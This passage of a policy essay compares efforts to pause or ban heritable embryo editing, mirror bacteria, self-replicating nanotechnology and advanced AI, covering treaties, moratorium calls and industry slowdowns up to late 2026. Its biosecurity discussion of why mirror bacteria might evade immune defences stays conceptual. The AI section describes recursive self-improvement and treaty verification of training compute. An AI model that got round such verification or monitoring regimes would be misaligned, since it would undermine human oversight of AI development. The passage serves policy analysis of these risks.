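The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 could count on anyone who broke the pause having to publish the results. He Jiankui did reveal his work by seeking credit for it, but only after the twins had been born. A clinic whose customers paid for privacy would have much less reason to announce what it had done.

No country permits anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 2020 policy survey found rules against it in 70 countries, but far less agreement about editing embryos that stay in the laboratory. Eleven countries explicitly allowed the laboratory work, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions) and 56 had no policy, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The center campaigns against heritable editing, and two of its staff helped write the survey.

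The bans take several forms:

- Most European Union countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a treaty that prohibits heritable editing, and Germany, Canada and Australia have bans in their own statutes, as The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) explains.
- Britain regulates editing as part of fertility treatment. A national authority licenses research on embryos up to 14 days old and has approved no clinical use.
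- In the United States, Congress has for about a decade attached a paragraph of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills, which stops the FDA from considering any trial with edited embryos. Since a trial needs the FDA's approval, this works as a ban. A separate rule keeps federal money out of research that creates or destroys embryos, but private donors and companies may pay for it.

The American ban is the weakest of these in form, because it lapses unless Congress renews it every year. Ben Hurlbut, an Arizona State University scholar who has criticised Asilomar's model of self-regulation, told Undark that the ban has nevertheless "held a line" and bought time for debate. The ban has probably done more than any declaration by scientists, since it denies companies legal access to the American market, however much money they raise.

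### Calls for a moratorium

After He's announcement, prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* in 2019 for a moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted laboratory research on embryos and treatment of somatic cells to continue. An advisory committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) also judged in March 2019 that it would be irresponsible for anyone to go ahead with heritable editing, but it did not recommend a moratorium, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*.

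Opinion among researchers then softened a little. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". South Africa's health department published guidelines in 2024 that Zou and colleagues found more encouraging than other countries' guidelines.

In May 2025 three organisations asked for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing: the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose more than 400 members include biotechnology companies, and two scientific societies for gene and cell therapy. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: nobody can yet make heritable editing safe, there is no compelling medical need for it, and the ethical questions remain open. They wanted governments to strengthen their bans and restrict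 access to the necessary equipment and materials, and they wanted researchers who went ahead anyway to get no academic or financial reward.

These organisations have an interest in the moratorium because their members develop treatments for somatic cells, and the birth of a child harmed by embryo editing could turn the public against all gene editing. In November 2025, after news of commercial projects, they warned in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* that such ventures could undermine trust in genetic medicine as a whole. Chemical companies also gave up something they did not sell when they supported the ban on chemical weapons, partly to protect their reputation. This interest does not make the safety argument wrong, and it gives the moratorium the support of an established industry, which few of Joy's proposals could expect.

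People who support a pause disagree about how it should end. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) call for a pause of at least ten years, and no use until society has reached a consensus. Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler supports a temporary, rolling ten-year moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026). Consensus may be unrealistic. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, most people in each of the 20 countries approved of editing to treat a serious condition that a baby would have at birth, but most people in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

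### The companies

Three American companies with plans to edit embryos became publicly known in 2025, and another followed in March 2026.

| Company | Aim and money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio (California) | Preventing disease, and also enhancement; was seeking investors in June 2025 | Stopped work in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics (New York) | Preventing genetic disease | Closed after a conflict between its founders |
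| Preventive (San Francisco) | Preventing severe inherited disease; about $30 million | Laboratory research |
| Origin Genomics (New York) | Repairing genes that cause disease | Testing its method on cells |

Preventive has the most money. Lucas Harrington, a gene-editing scientist, founded it, and its investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, according to Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*. Harrington says the company is doing careful preclinical work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive was also considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

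Cathy Tie, a Canadian entrepreneur, cofounded Manhattan Genomics in August 2025 under the name Manhattan Project. She hoped to make embryo editing a trillion-dollar business, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A*. After Manhattan Genomics closed, she started Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and to obey federal and state rules. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some seriously ill patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal ban. These laws seem unlikely to cover an embryo in a dish, since they were written for patients with few options left. Origin was testing its technology on cells in September 2026 (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

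An interview with Tie in *The Guardian* carried the headline *‘There is no way to stop this’* (Kleeman, 2026). The record so far only partly supports that claim. Two of the four companies closed within about a year of coming to public attention, without a regulator having to act. A report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society cited money troubles and internal conflict. But Tie started again very quickly, and a ban is weak if it depends on investors losing interest.

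The research has advanced faster than the companies have. In June 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported that it had used base editing on two sites in the DNA of human embryos, without the widespread chromosome damage that earlier CRISPR experiments had caused. The team did not intend to start a pregnancy. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the genome-editing researcher Alexis Komor, who thought that Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and opened the way to enhancement. Any such agreement was a loose one, since Chinese researchers had edited human embryos in 2015 and scientists published more than ten further papers on the subject over the next five years.

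Egli's results were also less reassuring than some headlines suggested. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, the team still found mosaicism and edits in the wrong places, and discovered new ways editing can harm an embryo. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos and has advertised its service to parents who want a smarter baby, plans to pay for the next phase of the research and hopes to bring such methods into clinics.

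Patent licences are a private obstacle to heritable editing that the moratorium campaigners did not create. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where base and prime editing were invented, licenses the patents, and its written licences forbid any use in heritable editing. These patents could slow companies down, whereas the patent on recombinant DNA gave them a reason to hurry. Any such effect would depend on the institute continuing to want the restriction and on courts enforcing the patents, which may limit it to some places.

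### Why mirror bacteria could be dangerous

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each molecule. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugar in its DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its internal chemistry should work just as well, since its parts would still fit together, but natural organisms would have trouble dealing with it.

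Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Receptors on immune cells bind to parts of a bacterium, and enzymes cut its proteins into fragments that other immune cells detect before the body makes its best antibodies. The receptors might not bind to mirror molecules, and the enzymes could hardly cut mirror proteins, so a mirror bacterium might multiply in a person, animal or crop plant without provoking much of a defence.

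Outside the body, predators and viruses keep natural bacteria in check. A virus that attacks bacteria has to use its host's machinery to copy itself, but a mirror cell's machinery could not read the virus's genes. An amoeba might swallow a mirror cell and be unable to digest it. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, warn that mirror bacteria could spread around the world, disrupt food chains and cause mass extinctions, and that attempts to contain them would probably fail.

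The mismatch would also handicap the bacterium, because most of the sugars and amino acids around it would have the wrong handedness. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, so it would not necessarily starve. One of the main uncertainties is how fast it could grow on such nutrients in soil or blood.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* and asked researchers, funders and governments to develop safeguards. Some of the scientists had earlier tried to make them. Their warning carries weight because they were arguing against their own projects, as Berg was in his letter of 1974. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined their analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute,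 said almost everyone agrees mirror life is a very bad idea.

Institutions responded quickly, considering that the danger does not yet exist. Some funders have withdrawn from such work, a UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a moratorium, and the WHO published questions and answers on the subject in 2026. That year the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board also issued a brief, summarised in its *Mirror Life*. The board rated the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from mirror cells that can copy themselves as extraordinarily high. It proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines", steps that no researcher should take. None of this binds laboratories the way the American spending paragraph or the Chinese criminal code does.

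*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) also describes a possible way to detect mirror life. This would help inspectors and doctors find the bacteria, but would not by itself enable anyone to kill them.

### Where to draw the line

Nobody wants to ban mirror molecules themselves. The body's enzymes break them down slowly, so a mirror drug could last longer than an ordinary one, and the UN advisers also expect uses in diagnosis and materials. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, so if one turns out to be harmful, its manufacturer can end the supply by stopping production.

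However, there are many steps between a single mirror molecule and a living mirror cell, and several are useful in themselves. Chemists can already build short mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA, and researchers have made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. A further step would be a mirror version of the ribosome, the large molecular machine that cells use to assemble proteins. It would let chemists make long mirror proteins far more easily, and it would be one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell to build. A red line before the ribosome would leave a wide safety margin but might prevent the development of some medicines. Almost no medicines would be lost if the line were drawn at the complete cell instead, but by then a careless or malicious group would have most of the parts.

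Cuéllar and colleagues think it is possible to prevent mirror bacteria without unduly hindering work on mirror molecules. But they admit that the red lines are not yet clear, and scientists were still discussing them at a meeting in Manchester in September 2025. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, Cara (2026) describes scientists who want to ban or heavily restrict the research.

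Other researchers think the risk cannot yet be assessed, because the organism is hypothetical and much of the argument rests on inference. They have a point about the probabilities. Nobody has measured how an immune system copes with a living mirror bacterium, and the worst forecasts would come true only if it could evade many different defences at once and still find enough nutrients. But the only conclusive experiment would be to make one. Scientists could relax the recombinant DNA rules as evidence came in because they could test weakened bacteria behind barriers. With mirror bacteria, they can safely test only the parts, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. This is a reason to allow research on mirror molecules, but hardly to build the cell.

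### Customers, laboratories and the forbidden act

The clearest use for mirror bacteria would be to make mirror drugs, and conventional chemistry can already make such molecules. No patients are waiting for the bacteria, no start-up is selling them, and scientists who give them up lose a research goal but keep their livelihoods. That could change if a mirror drug sold well and remained expensive to synthesise, because its manufacturer would want a cheaper method. Heritable editing already has willing customers. A few are couples who have no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically their own, and they lose a great deal if they are refused. Most of the others could use embryo screening, or want an enhancement that may not work.

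The two fields differ even more in how many groups could breach a limit. In 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers trying to create mirror bacteria. They thought it would take more than ten years, or perhaps less with help from AI and an investment of $500 million to $1 billion. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. A handful of large funders could therefore block the work for now if they all refused to pay for it, although Cuéllar and colleagues warn that researchers would otherwise look for a more willing funder. Continued progress on the components will lower the price.

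Embryo editing, by contrast, needs an IVF clinic and a competent laboratory. Harrington estimated in 2024 that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Berry told the Berkeley audience that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. The three gene therapy organisations think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Both estimates could be right, because editing embryos badly, as He Jiankui did, is much quicker than doing it safely.

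The forbidden act in embryo editing, transferring an edited embryo to a womb, is narrow and easy to define. All the earlier steps happen in a dish, and a government can allow them and still have the chance to stop the transfer. If somebody breaks the rule, the harm is serious but falls on one child and perhaps that child's descendants, and the authorities still have time to prosecute and to prevent the next case.

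A ban on making a living mirror cell would be just as narrow, but a government could not safely wait for someone to break it before enforcing it. If the warnings are right, a single escape could be irreversible. The prohibition has to begin earlier, at some point in the research on mirror enzymes and ribosomes. That research has medical value, and the scientists who understand it best are often the ones doing it. Cuéllar and colleagues expect some of these scientists to defend their own lines of research even where these would make mirror bacteria easier to build, and want ethicists, industry and civil society groups to have a say before governments set the red lines.

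## Nanotechnology: a field that was funded, not given up

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium or Eric Drexler's self-copying assembler, the machine that Joy feared most in nanotechnology. Biologists have asked one another not to make the bacterium, but the American government launched a large nanotechnology research programme a few months before Joy's essay appeared and has funded it ever since.

### Two meanings of nanotechnology

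Most of the money did not go to assemblers. The American government defines nanotechnology by size, as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Materials can behave differently at this scale, for example by conducting heat better or changing colour. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) lists projects such as anti-fog coatings for space helmets, paper water filters containing silver, and particles that slowly release a drug against opioid overdoses. Jacobstein (2006) remarks in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that most of chemistry would meet a definition based on size alone.

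Drexler used "nanotechnology" to refer to machines such as assemblers, which would follow a program to repeatedly position reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants. Such machines would pose different dangers from materials such as carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. A nanotube might harm a worker who inhales it, but it cannot make copies of itself, as an assembler might.

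Joy knew the difference but treated progress in one kind of nanotechnology as evidence for the other. After 1989, physicists had persuaded him that Drexler's version might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he went back to Drexler's book. Joy now thought the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within 20 years, although a molecule that works as a switch is far from a machine that can build switches. He also expected molecular electronics to become so lucrative within a decade that investment would rise in all kinds of nanotechnology. Investment did rise, but no one had built an assembler by 2020, when the 20 years ended.

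### What governments spent

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. According to the White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), he asked Congress for $497 million for 2001, up 84 percent from $270 million the year before. Of this, $217 million was for the National Science Foundation and $110 million for the Department of Defense. The American Institute of Physics reported that the spending bills so far provided less than he had requested, though senators responsible for them praised the research.

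By 2026 the initiative's total funding had reached nearly $47 billion, including the $1.45 billion that the Trump administration requested for that year. The request was about a third below estimated spending for 2025, mainly because of cuts at the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Fear of assemblers probably did not motivate the cuts, since the same request would have raised military spending on nanotechnology to $394 million, more than double the 2016 figure. Some of the research is meant to make computer chips more efficient for artificial intelligence, another of Joy's three fields.

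By January 2003, more than 30 national governments had started nanoscience programmes, according to ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003). The European Union had set aside $1.3 billion for 2002–2006, and Taiwan had announced $667 million over six years. Unlike Nixon with germ weapons, a president who wanted to end nanotechnology would have had to persuade dozens of governments and many companies.

### The Foresight guidelines

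People who wanted molecular manufacturing were also the first to propose limits on it. In February 1999 Drexler, Ralph Merkle and ten others met in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation. The Foresight Institute published a version in June 2000. Its central rule was against replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and Kurzweil soon cited that rule as an example of fine-grained relinquishment.

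The guidelines also suggested ways to build the limit into a machine:

- Designers could make it depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped.
- It could need instructions by broadcast before it made a copy, as in Merkle's design.
- It could have a termination date.
- Designers could encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole. Evolution depends on small errors that leave a working organism, whereas an error here would leave a useless machine.

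Joy joined a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000, a month after his essay came out. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, and the drafters adopted a version of the idea. He was still promoting insurance requirements in 2006.

The group declined to endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. This worry is reasonable for a machine that a small group could build alone, but much less convincing for one that the world's best-equipped laboratories do not know how to build.

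The drafters had hoped that organisations paying for nanotechnology research would adopt the guidelines. Jacobstein, who led the later revisions, admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation "made acceptance difficult". By 2006 he had turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. The drafters had modelled the guidelines on the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, but the NIH could withhold grants and the Foresight Institute had no such power.

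Nanotechnologists also had no replicator experiments for the rule to stop. Biologists, by contrast, were already joining DNA from different species when Berg's committee asked for a pause in 1974. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) recommended considering a meeting like Asilomar when self-replicating nanotechnology became imminent.

### A moratorium call and a report on particles

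The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Winnipeg, Canada, wanted much more. In *The Big Down* it called on governments to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, because regulators had no rules for them and nobody knew how such particles might build up in people or the environment. It also said that molecular manufacturing should not go ahead "even in the laboratory" until society had understood and assessed it. The group proposed an international convention to evaluate new technologies, and relied on the precautionary principle, under which those who introduce a technology must show that it is safe.

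The demand about molecular manufacturing comes close to relinquishment as Joy meant it, since it would have stopped research as well as products. On its website, the ETC Group has also called for a ban on "self-assembling nanomaterials". That ban would cover much more than gray goo. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure, as soap molecules do in water, but do not copy themselves. Chemists use the process for many ordinary purposes.

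Officials and observers of the field called the recommendations misguided, according to Semiconductor Digest. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which took the dangers of molecular manufacturing seriously, warned in a reply carried by Nanotechnology Now that a worldwide shutdown would drive research underground and could create a black market. Kurzweil had made the same objection to Joy. The objection has some force for nanoparticles, which companies already knew how to make, but a black market in assemblers could not have existed until somebody invented an assembler.

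No government adopted the general moratorium, but the campaign may have helped get particles discussed. ETC Group's *Nanotech*, published in July 2004, noted that governments in Europe and North America were beginning to concede that their safety rules might be inadequate.

Later that month Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published their own study. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) summarises their position that the field offered many benefits, that the public should debate it, and that scientists urgently needed to study how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. They also recommended regulating people's exposure to nanoparticles, which they regarded as one small area of the field. They were therefore proposing to manage a specific hazard and let the rest of the field continue.

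This approach had more influence than the moratorium call, but it did not settle the matter. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *5 years on* records that the Responsible Nano Forum marked the report's fifth anniversary by collecting 28 contributions on its legacy and the work that remained. In the United States, "responsible development", the budget category that includes safety research, received $53.9 million in 2024, or 2.4 percent of the nanotechnology initiative's spending. The 2026 budget request proposed cutting this to $15.5 million, or about 1 percent. It included no nanotechnology funding for the federal institute that studies workplace hazards, which had spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024.

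### Why nobody built an assembler

Many chemists thought assemblers were impossible. The best known was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckyballs, football-shaped molecules of 60 carbon atoms. He and Drexler debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need several "fingers" around each reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they carried.

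Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He thought machines could work as ribosomes do in cells, by bringing reactive molecules together in the right position and letting them bond. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which rules out many materials that engineers want, such as steel and silicon crystals.

Smalley was right that a biological example does not prove that a machine could build in diamond or silicon. But his objection about fingers applied to a design Drexler disowned, and could not rule out every other way of positioning molecules. Drexler had calculations but no working device. Some chemists took a position between them. *Toward replicatable, multifunctional, nanoscaffolded machines* (2003) accepts that self-replicating nanorobots had drawn solid criticism, but argues that chemists already had many of the pieces for molecular structures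 that could be copied with outside help.

Money was another obstacle, because an assembler has no obvious first product. A company can sell a stronger coating as soon as it works, but one developing molecular manufacturing would have to pay for years of work on tools and parts before it could make anything that customers could not buy more cheaply elsewhere. In 2006 Jacobstein thought that productive nanosystems (molecular systems that manufacture things) might take more than a decade to mature. Recombinant DNA was much easier to turn into a business, since bacteria already copied themselves and could soon make insulin.

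Robert Freitas, who designs molecular machines on paper, estimated that developing a "nanofactory" would take 20 years and around $1 billion, according to the Foresight Institute. That is about 2 percent of what the American initiative has cost. The true cost might be many times higher, because Freitas was an advocate and nobody can reliably price a machine whose basic steps have not been demonstrated. Still, governments had enough money to make a serious attempt and spent it on other things.

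Drexler stopped regarding free-living replicators as useful. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing does not need general-purpose machines that copy themselves and find their own energy. Jacobstein describes the alternative as a factory in which specialised molecular tools make small parts and other machines join these into larger ones. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory's machines would not be autonomous replicators by Jacobstein's definition, which requires a device to contain both the equipment and the full instructions for building another like itself.

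If this is right, engineers could give up the most dangerous design and lose almost nothing, which would be unusual for fine-grained relinquishment. But this argument would only explain why a sensible manufacturer would leave out the replicators. Nobody has built the safer factory either, so Drexler's change of mind cannot be the main reason assemblers do not exist. Jacobstein also warned that a skilled and determined group might turn a safe system into an autonomous one.

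### Restraint or difficulty?

People can renounce only what they could have had, or believed they could have. South Africa had six bombs when de Klerk ordered their destruction, and the biologists who signed Berg's letter could have done the experiments they put off. A comparable case in nanotechnology would be a laboratory that had the parts, the money and a plan for a replicator, and stopped because of the danger. Funding records could also be evidence of renunciation if they showed that reviewers had rejected proposals as too dangerous rather than unworkable.

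Most of the public evidence suggests that difficulty, rather than an agreement to abstain, has kept scientists from building self-replicators. The National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* presented such a device as a challenge for researchers and raised the question of what ethical controls its creation and use would need. Scientists would probably not have set this challenge if they had agreed to leave replicators alone. The Foresight Institute also paired its guidelines with a call for vigorous research in democratic countries, partly to get ahead of secret work by undemocratic regimes.

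Fear may still have slowed the work indirectly. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children, and scientists who depended on public funds had good reason to avoid being associated with gray goo. If agencies avoided molecular manufacturing because it was embarrassing, alarm about assemblers reduced the effort to build them, even though nobody had decided they were too dangerous to build. This is only a guess, which could be checked against the agencies' internal papers.

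An easier test is to look at the components. If researchers had made every part of a replicator and then declined to combine them, restraint would be the better explanation for its absence. But they have made only much simpler devices. Chemists have built a molecular motor that turns in one direction, in four steps driven by light and temperature changes, and speeds up different chemical reactions at different steps. An assembler would also need to control which reaction happens, but the motor does not put parts together or copy itself.

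DNA nanotechnology has come closer to replication. Researchers choose DNA sequences so that the strands fold and stick together in a planned shape. In 2011 a group at New York University that included Nadrian Seeman, the founder of the field, used a pattern of DNA tiles to direct the assembly of copies. The researchers had to supply fresh tiles and carry out the steps of each cycle themselves, so the tiles could not have multiplied outdoors. The tiles therefore met the Foresight Institute's main rule, and no one had to give up a more capable design.

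Chemists have also found ways to make precise structures without assemblers. Omar Yaghi and two other scientists won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal ions. Chemists have made more than 100,000 kinds, and companies sell some for capturing carbon dioxide. These crystals are not machines, and their success gives investors another reason to fund materials before machines. Scientists would face the choice Joy wanted them to make only if somebody learned to build a replicator that could find its own parts and energy.

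## Attempts to halt advanced AI

Nobody ever built the assembler, but companies have built artificial intelligence, which Joy included under robotics. More than a billion people use it. The companies also use AI to develop its successors, which comes close to Joy's fear that robots would make evolved copies of themselves. Many people have asked the companies to stop, but they disagree about what should stop.

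Governments could forbid training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and for the largest models this takes thousands of specialised chips. Such a rule would stop the largest training runs, whatever their purpose.

Governments could instead ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Such a ban would target the danger directly, but nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence.

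Giving up all AI research would be relinquishment in Joy's widest sense and would extend to work on speech recognition and self-driving cars.

| Date | Who asked | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, in an open letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| October 2025 | The same institute, in a statement | Building superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the public strongly supports it |
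| November 2025 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research leading toward superintelligence | Possibly decades |
| November 2026 | Four nonprofits, in a lawsuit | New models at five American companies | As long as a court orders |
| December 2026 | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | AI research and development | The United States and China agree on a slowdown, or talks fail |

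The AI Futures Project comes closest to calling for a halt to all AI research, but the halt would be temporary. No proposal in the table would give up the field permanently.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and to use the time to write shared safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

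The biologists who signed Berg's letter in 1974 promised to hold back their own experiments, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, which was meant to stop their work.

The institute's next appeal had no time limit. The signatories wanted superintelligence prohibited until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", Bloomberg Law reported on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president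 Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates among them.

The text's brevity probably helped such different people to agree, but it did not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or when ordinary work on a better model becomes work on superintelligence. A company could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was only improving its programming assistant.

### A treaty with computing limits

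Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have tried to fill in those details. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training everywhere.

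The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring by inspectors, and smaller projects would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as many.

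The coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing ones through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and the authorities would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing AI models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

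These numbers are consistent with each other. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

Thresholds based on computing power weaken over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in under three weeks. The thresholds for chemical inspections do not weaken in this way, because a tonne of thiodiglycol makes no more mustard gas today than it did in 1997.

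The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help anyone evade verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think it could work here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could watch for violations by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. Application-specific systems such as self-driving cars would stay legal, but the proposal would still give up part of a science as well as limit large computers. This makes it much closer to what Joy had in mind than any of the weapons treaties he cited.

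### The companies ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the whole industry to advance capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

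Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside the leading companies, with their own offices, access badges and laptops. He also proposed international agreements of increasing difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Governments could first ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might then agree to test models before release. The hardest step would be limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

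Those treaties are precedents for limiting weapons rather than giving them up, since neither superpower gave up its missiles. Missiles are also easier to count than improvements in software. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, needed Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate how fast the company was progressing. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The data ran from mid-August to late October, covering a month before Amodei's essay and only about six weeks after it. They show how fast Anthropic was moving when he asked for a slowdown, but are a poor test of whether it slowed down afterwards.

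CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division six days after the essay. They argue that competitors who agree to slow down are breaking antitrust law, because subscribers get less for their money. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. The biologists of 1974 did not face this risk, because they were not selling anything. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies. President Donald Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, saying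 that it could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic then decided on its own to delay pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. No leading laboratory announced as much in response to the 2023 letter, but the delay is short and the company can end it whenever it likes.

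Amodei has written that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might develop it first and the world would lose great benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. The essay's proposals for legislation include a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to the outline in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026).

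The AI Futures Project disagreed the next day. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slower American pace would not be enough without an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and to persuade China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as the competition allows if China insists on racing.

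### A lawsuit and a White House accord

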